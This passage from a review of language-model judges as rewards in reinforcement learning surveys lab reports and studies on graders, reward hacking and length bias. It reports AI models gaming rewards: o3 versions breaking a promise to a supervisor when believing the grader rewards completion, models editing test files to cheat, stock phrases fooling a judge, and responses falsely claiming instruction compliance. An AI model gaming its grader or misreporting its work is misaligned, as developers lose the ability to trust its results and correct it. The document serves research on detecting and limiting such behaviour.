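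All three rewards came from Qwen3-4B, a small judge that graded with its thinking mode off. The comparison therefore shows which reward works best with a weak judge. A yes-or-no verdict can work well with a stronger judge, as in the experiments by Su, Whitehouse and their colleagues. Training on 100,000 different questions whose answers rules could check gave 52.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 20.8 on GPQA-General, so SciRubric's advantage was limited to the open-ended test.

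### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

A policy can exploit a judge without representing the judge, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. A more capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model trying to earn reward behaves the same as one trying to follow the developers' intentions.

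Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described a grader that rewards finishing a task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but couldn't finish without it.

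The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Neutral choices of coding style showed a similar trend across 14 sets of tasks. When the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, the later versions sided with the grader more often. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

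After models learned in training to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files, they also shifted further towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The grader in these documents was an automatic code grader, so the results concern reinforcement learning in general more than language models used as judges. The evidence for a trend during training also comes from a single run and mostly short coding tasks. Still, the evidence raises a problem for defences that find a trick and train against it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such training could teach a reward-seeking model what the grader now checks without changing the model's aims. They didn't test this on any of the defences described here.

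## What AI laboratories report about judges in their own training

Most policies in the experiments above had fewer than 10 billion parameters, but AI laboratories train far larger ones. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. Laboratories often publish a technical report with a new model, and some of these reports describe the graders used in training. Such a report is good evidence that a grader works well enough for a large training run, but much weaker evidence that the grader made the model better, because laboratories change many things between models and rarely repeat a full run with a different grader.

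### Which tasks get a judge

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training that combined rules with a reward model. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could, because a policy can't easily manipulate them. Programs checked mathematical answers written in a fixed format and ran code against tests. For free-form questions with a known answer, the reward model judged whether the response matched that answer. For tasks such as creative writing, it received only the question and the response. DeepSeek trained the reward model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward, and reports that this helped limit reward hacking on certain tasks.

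Later laboratories made this division differently. The table compares DeepSeek's division with those in ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), MiniMax's *MiniMax-M1* (2025), and Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

| Report | Rules or tests | Judge with a reference | Judge or scalar model without a reference |
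|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Mathematics in a fixed format, code | Free-form questions with a known answer | Creative writing and similar tasks |
| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Code, logic puzzles | Mathematics, physics, chemistry | Creative writing, translation, role-play |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Reasoning tasks, instructions, format | General tasks with a reference | General tasks without one (scalar model) |
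| *MiniMax-M1* | Mathematics, logic, code | Science and facts; creative writing, with a response to beat | None described |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Code, exact instructions | None described | Creative writing, open-ended questions, subtler instructions |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Reasoning, agent tasks, most image tasks | None described | Chat, coding, search, documents and other artifacts |

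Kimi K2 also trained on mathematics, science and logic problems with known answers, but Moonshot doesn't say what kind of checker compared the answers. Step 3.5 Flash, described earlier, is closest to ByteDance's division.

The choice of data strongly affects the choice of grader, as MiniMax's mathematics problems show. MiniMax removed proofs, true-or-false questions and problems with several parts, then kept only problems whose answers its rule-based checker could read, which left nearly 50,000. Logic puzzles and code brought the number of samples that programs could grade to well over 130,000. MiniMax's generative reward model graded another 25,000, or only about 15% of all the samples.

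ByteDance used a judge for all 100,000 of its mathematics and science problems, including some mathematics problems it rewrote to have whole-number answers. Rules can check those answers just as well as the judge, so the judge's advantage must have come mainly from the other problems.

Rules can also do more than match short answers. On image tasks, Moonshot gives partial credit based on how much of the correct region the policy marks, or how many characters of a text it reads correctly. If the reward is one minus the share of characters that need changing, misreading "180 minutes" as "130 minutes" earns 0.91.

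In Kimi K2.5, Moonshot uses judges in addition to rule-based checks, not only where such checks are unavailable. Tests can establish that a coding agent's web page works, and a generative reward model can then assess whether it looks good and has the right amount of detail. This makes sense when many working answers differ in quality, but it also gives the policy a judge to exploit on tasks that rules alone could have graded.

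### ByteDance's verifier with and without reasoning

ByteDance built two reference-guided judges. Seed-Verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns "YES" if the two answers are equivalent. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons at length before giving its verdict. ByteDance trained it by reinforcement learning alongside ordinary mathematics problems.

| Judge | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on 456 hard cases |
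|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | over 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | over 99% | 99.3% |

On the hard cases, Seed-Verifier made about 79 errors and the second judge made three. ByteDance chose these cases because Seed-Verifier couldn't handle them reliably, which lowers its score. VerifyBench-Hard has the same effect on the judges used to select its cases. On the training examples, which are probably closer to what the judges see in use, their scores differed by about one point.

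*Seed1.5-Thinking* lists three faults in judges that reasoning reduces: inconsistent verdicts, errors on unusual cases and reward hacking. An inconsistent Seed-Verifier might accept 524288 as equal to 2¹⁹ once and reject it the next time. According to the mathematics of noisy rewards, this is the least harmful kind of error, because it mostly slows learning. The claim about reward hacking matters more. ByteDance argues that a judge without reasoning can reward answers that exploit loopholes, and that detailed reasoning makes this harder.

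The training experiments described earlier suggest instead that reasoning can make a judge easier to exploit. The policies Huang and colleagues trained exploited a small reasoning verifier but not xVerify, which gives its verdict immediately. Asking Qwen2.5 judges to reason and vote also sometimes made them accept more empty answers. ByteDance's judge may be safer because it is a stronger model or because it learned to verify by reinforcement learning. But its accuracy on the 456 labelled answers can't show whether it is safer, since a policy in training may find answers unlike any of them.

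The reasoning judge also uses much more computing power. ByteDance considers the extra computation worthwhile and believes that precise rewards are crucial for strong reasoning, but its description of the verifiers includes no comparison of policies trained with each one.

A better judge can't help if the reference is wrong, so ByteDance also checked the references. It had strong reasoning models answer each question several times. Human experts reviewed the question if the models' answers agreed with each other but not with the reference, or if the models needed very little reasoning to reach a different answer. This catches many mistakes without experts having to review every question, but it misses a wrong reference when the models give the same wrong answer.

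### A known weakness in a production judge

According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score responses to general tasks that had a reference answer. Two months later, Zhao, Liu and colleagues published a training run that used the same model as a judge, in which the policy learned to exploit it with a stock phrase. Qwen3 evidently didn't collapse in this way, perhaps because Alibaba used a better prompt, filtered out empty answers, or stopped training before the policy found the flaw. Qwen3's training also mixed this reward with others, so a policy that wrote only stock phrases would have lost reward on tasks graded by rules.

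MiniMax tested its judge more deliberately. The judge grades how well a response agrees with the known answer on a five-step scale. According to *MiniMax-M1*, people labelled responses across many subjects, with an emphasis on cases that rules get wrong, and MiniMax measured the judge's accuracy on this set. It also ran a best-of-N test, in which the judge picks one of N responses to each question. If at least one response is correct for 80% of questions but the judge picks a correct one for only 72%, the 8-point gap is due to the judge's errors, because a perfect judge would pick a correct response whenever there was one. MiniMax used both measures to improve the judge's training data and prompt, but its description of these tests doesn't include the scores.

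### Rewards for tasks without a correct answer

For open-ended tasks, ByteDance uses a pairwise generative reward model that compares two responses and takes the probability of "YES" or "NO" as the reward. ByteDance reports that training is more stable than with conventional scalar reward models, especially when a run mixes open-ended tasks with mathematics, and suggests this is because conventional models sometimes produce extreme scores. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, the same range as a yes-or-no verdict on a mathematics problem. If a scalar model gave one poem a score of 12, that poem could influence an update far more than any correct mathematics answer.

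GRPO avoids much of this problem by dividing by each group's standard deviation, but Moonshot's formulas in both Kimi reports only subtract the group's mean reward. In the earlier example of four nearly equal rewards, the advantages would then be +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01 instead of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Without the division, the developer has to keep the scores of different graders on comparable scales.

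MiniMax's judge compares the policy's response with a reference response. The reward is 1 if the policy's response is better, 0 if the two are similar and −1 if it is worse. To find the most suitable reference for each prompt, MiniMax collects candidates from its own and other companies' models, checks their quality, and then runs a Swiss-style tournament, in which each candidate is compared with others that have a similar record. Ranking 16 candidates in four rounds takes 32 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120. The most suitable reference is presumably one that the policy beats only some of the time.

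*Echo-N1* (2025), which describes a smaller project to train a model for empathetic conversation, tested whether comparing responses with a fixed reference delays reward hacking. The rewards came from WorldPM, a scalar reward model. Hacking began after about 3,000 training samples when the reward was WorldPM's raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the probability that the response was better than the reference.

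The researchers conclude that rewards based on references work better for tasks without a correct answer. A delay of a third is useful, but the policy still learned to exploit the reward. The reference also may not have given WorldPM any information about which response was better. If the probability comes from the usual Bradley–Terry formula, it depends only on the difference between the response's score and the reference's, so the ranking of the rollouts stays the same, but extreme scores earn less additional reward. Increasing the response's lead over the reference from 2 to 6 adds 4 to the raw score but only 0.12 to the probability.

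Alibaba used a scalar model trained on human preferences when it had no reference answer. A generative judge might have done better. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on real users' requests, with an ordinary Qwen3-8B as the judge. The policy's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 rose from 22.4% to 32.7%, compared with 25.4% and 26.4% when two scalar models of the same size supplied the reward. But a language model also graded this test, which may favour the policy trained with a judge of the same general kind.

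### A model that grades itself

Moonshot used Kimi K2 as both policy and judge on open-ended tasks. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, the model first learned to judge from preference data during fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it wrote several responses to each prompt and ranked them by comparing pairs against rubrics. Moonshot doesn't explain how it converts a response's rank into a numerical reward.

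The rubrics fall into three sets. Core rubrics describe the behaviour Moonshot wants everywhere, such as clear and relevant answers, natural conversation and an objective tone without flattery. Human annotators wrote a second set for particular kinds of instruction. The third set contains prohibitions meant to prevent reward hacking. One bans opening with praise for the user or the question, and another bans any sentence that explains why the response is good.

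The second ban applies to the false refusals that policies presented as correct responses in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments. But K2 can weigh even mandatory rubrics against its own judgement, so a persuasive response might still get past the ban. Lyu and colleagues' policies also learned another trick whenever a rule blocked the first.

Moonshot separately checks whether responses follow instructions. A program tests exact requirements such as length, a language model judges the subtler ones, and a third check looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed the instructions. In the earlier example of an advertisement with the heading "Under 100 Characters", the program would count the characters instead of relying on the heading.

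A model that grades itself could drift towards whatever it already scores highly. To prevent this, Moonshot keeps training the judge on the policy's responses to problems with known answers. The known answers let Moonshot check the judge's verdicts and correct the judge as the policy changes. The judge also learns from the kind of responses it will grade, which helped in Whitehouse and colleagues' experiments.

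Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks, but two studies give reason to doubt how far it will. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the style of reasoning that helps a judge check whether answers are correct made it less accurate on preferences. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a model that graded itself judged far worse when it had no labelled preferences to learn from. K2 had such labels at the start, so its judge doesn't depend on mathematics alone. Moonshot's account of the method doesn't give the judge's accuracy on creative writing before and after the updates.

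Moonshot describes overconfidence as a likely side effect of its rubrics. They favour direct, decisive answers and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", so the model may sound too certain when a question is ambiguous. This would be a failure of the rubric rather than of the judge, as with Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics. A more accurate judge would apply the same rubric more strictly and could make the overconfidence worse.

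For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot extended generative reward models to agents that write code, search the web and produce documents. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes using several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to limit reward hacking. A policy then cannot exploit a gap in one rubric on every task. Varying the rubrics gives less protection against flaws in the model that applies them, since those flaws would probably affect its scores under every rubric.

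### Length bias in production

MiniMax gives the clearest account of a judge misleading a policy in a large training run. Its generative reward model rated longer responses above shorter ones that were as good or better. Group-based training can then give the longest rollouts large advantages, even if all rollouts in the group are equally good.

Before using the judge, MiniMax tried to correct its length bias by training it on responses of many lengths and qualities, adding examples designed to expose the bias, and changing the model's architecture. *MiniMax-M1* reports that these measures frequently failed to prevent length bias during training, even after offline tests. This matches the pattern Gao and colleagues described, in which a policy produces responses longer than any in the reward model's training data.

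MiniMax therefore watches for the bias while the policy trains, checking whether responses keep getting longer and earning more reward without solving more tasks or reasoning more deeply. When this happens, it immediately recalibrates the judge. It also clips and normalises rewards so that extreme scores have less effect.

The approach relies on having some measure of success besides the judge's score. Such a measure is easy to find for science questions with known answers but much harder to find for essays. Recalibration also changes the standard partway through training, so a developer can't directly compare rewards from before and after. Monitoring for length won't reveal a policy that has learned to flatter or invent facts. MiniMax gives no figures for how often it had to recalibrate or how much longer the responses had become.

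The order of training may also help. MiniMax starts with tasks that rules can grade and gradually mixes in tasks that need a judge. It does this mainly to preserve the model's reasoning skills, but this order also gives the policy less time to find the judge's flaws.

In training Kimi K2, Moonshot set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, and cut off and penalised responses that exceeded it. This limit doesn't depend on the judge, so it holds even if the judge is flawed, but a policy can still pad its answers up to the maximum. Moonshot also found that models trained under a strict limit often failed to make use of extra tokens on hard problems.

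A later method called Toggle alternates between training with a length limit and training without one. It sets each problem's limit from the lengths of correct responses, and applies it only when the policy already solves the problem often enough. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, Toggle cut output length by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance. Because the method requires correct responses to be identified, it can't set a limit for an essay or a condolence letter, where a judge's preference for length does the most damage.

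### Whether the graders caused the gains

People as well as language models rated some of the finished models highly, which would be unlikely if those models had merely learned to fool their judges. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard, and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 blind votes from users. ByteDance's human evaluators gave Seed1.5-Thinking 8% more positive feedback than DeepSeek-R1 on non-reasoning tasks.

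But such results depend on the whole model, including its pre-training, fine-tuning data and size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro won 350 of 527 comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing reports in Chinese, which doesn't show how much the reward contributed. A laboratory that trained the same model with different graders would still need several runs with each, because ByteDance found that two runs of reinforcement learning sometimes differed by as much as 10 points, more than most of the gains from better judges in the controlled comparisons.

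Tests that resemble the reward are even weaker evidence. Moonshot trained a judge to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the provided documents, and modelled the judge on the FACTS Grounding benchmark. Kimi K2 then scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, ahead of every other open model Moonshot tested. Three language models grade that benchmark, so part of the score may reflect what such graders accept.

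The laboratories also differ in what they disclose. ByteDance reports its verifiers' accuracy, Alibaba names the model that grades against references, and Moonshot published K2's core rubrics and prohibitions. For K2.5, Moonshot lists the qualities its judges look for, such as helpfulness and visual appeal, but gives neither their rubrics nor their accuracy.

All these models come from Chinese laboratories, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may grade their models' answers quite differently. OpenAI's research on CriticGPT doesn't settle this, because McAleese and colleagues didn't use its critiques to train a better policy.
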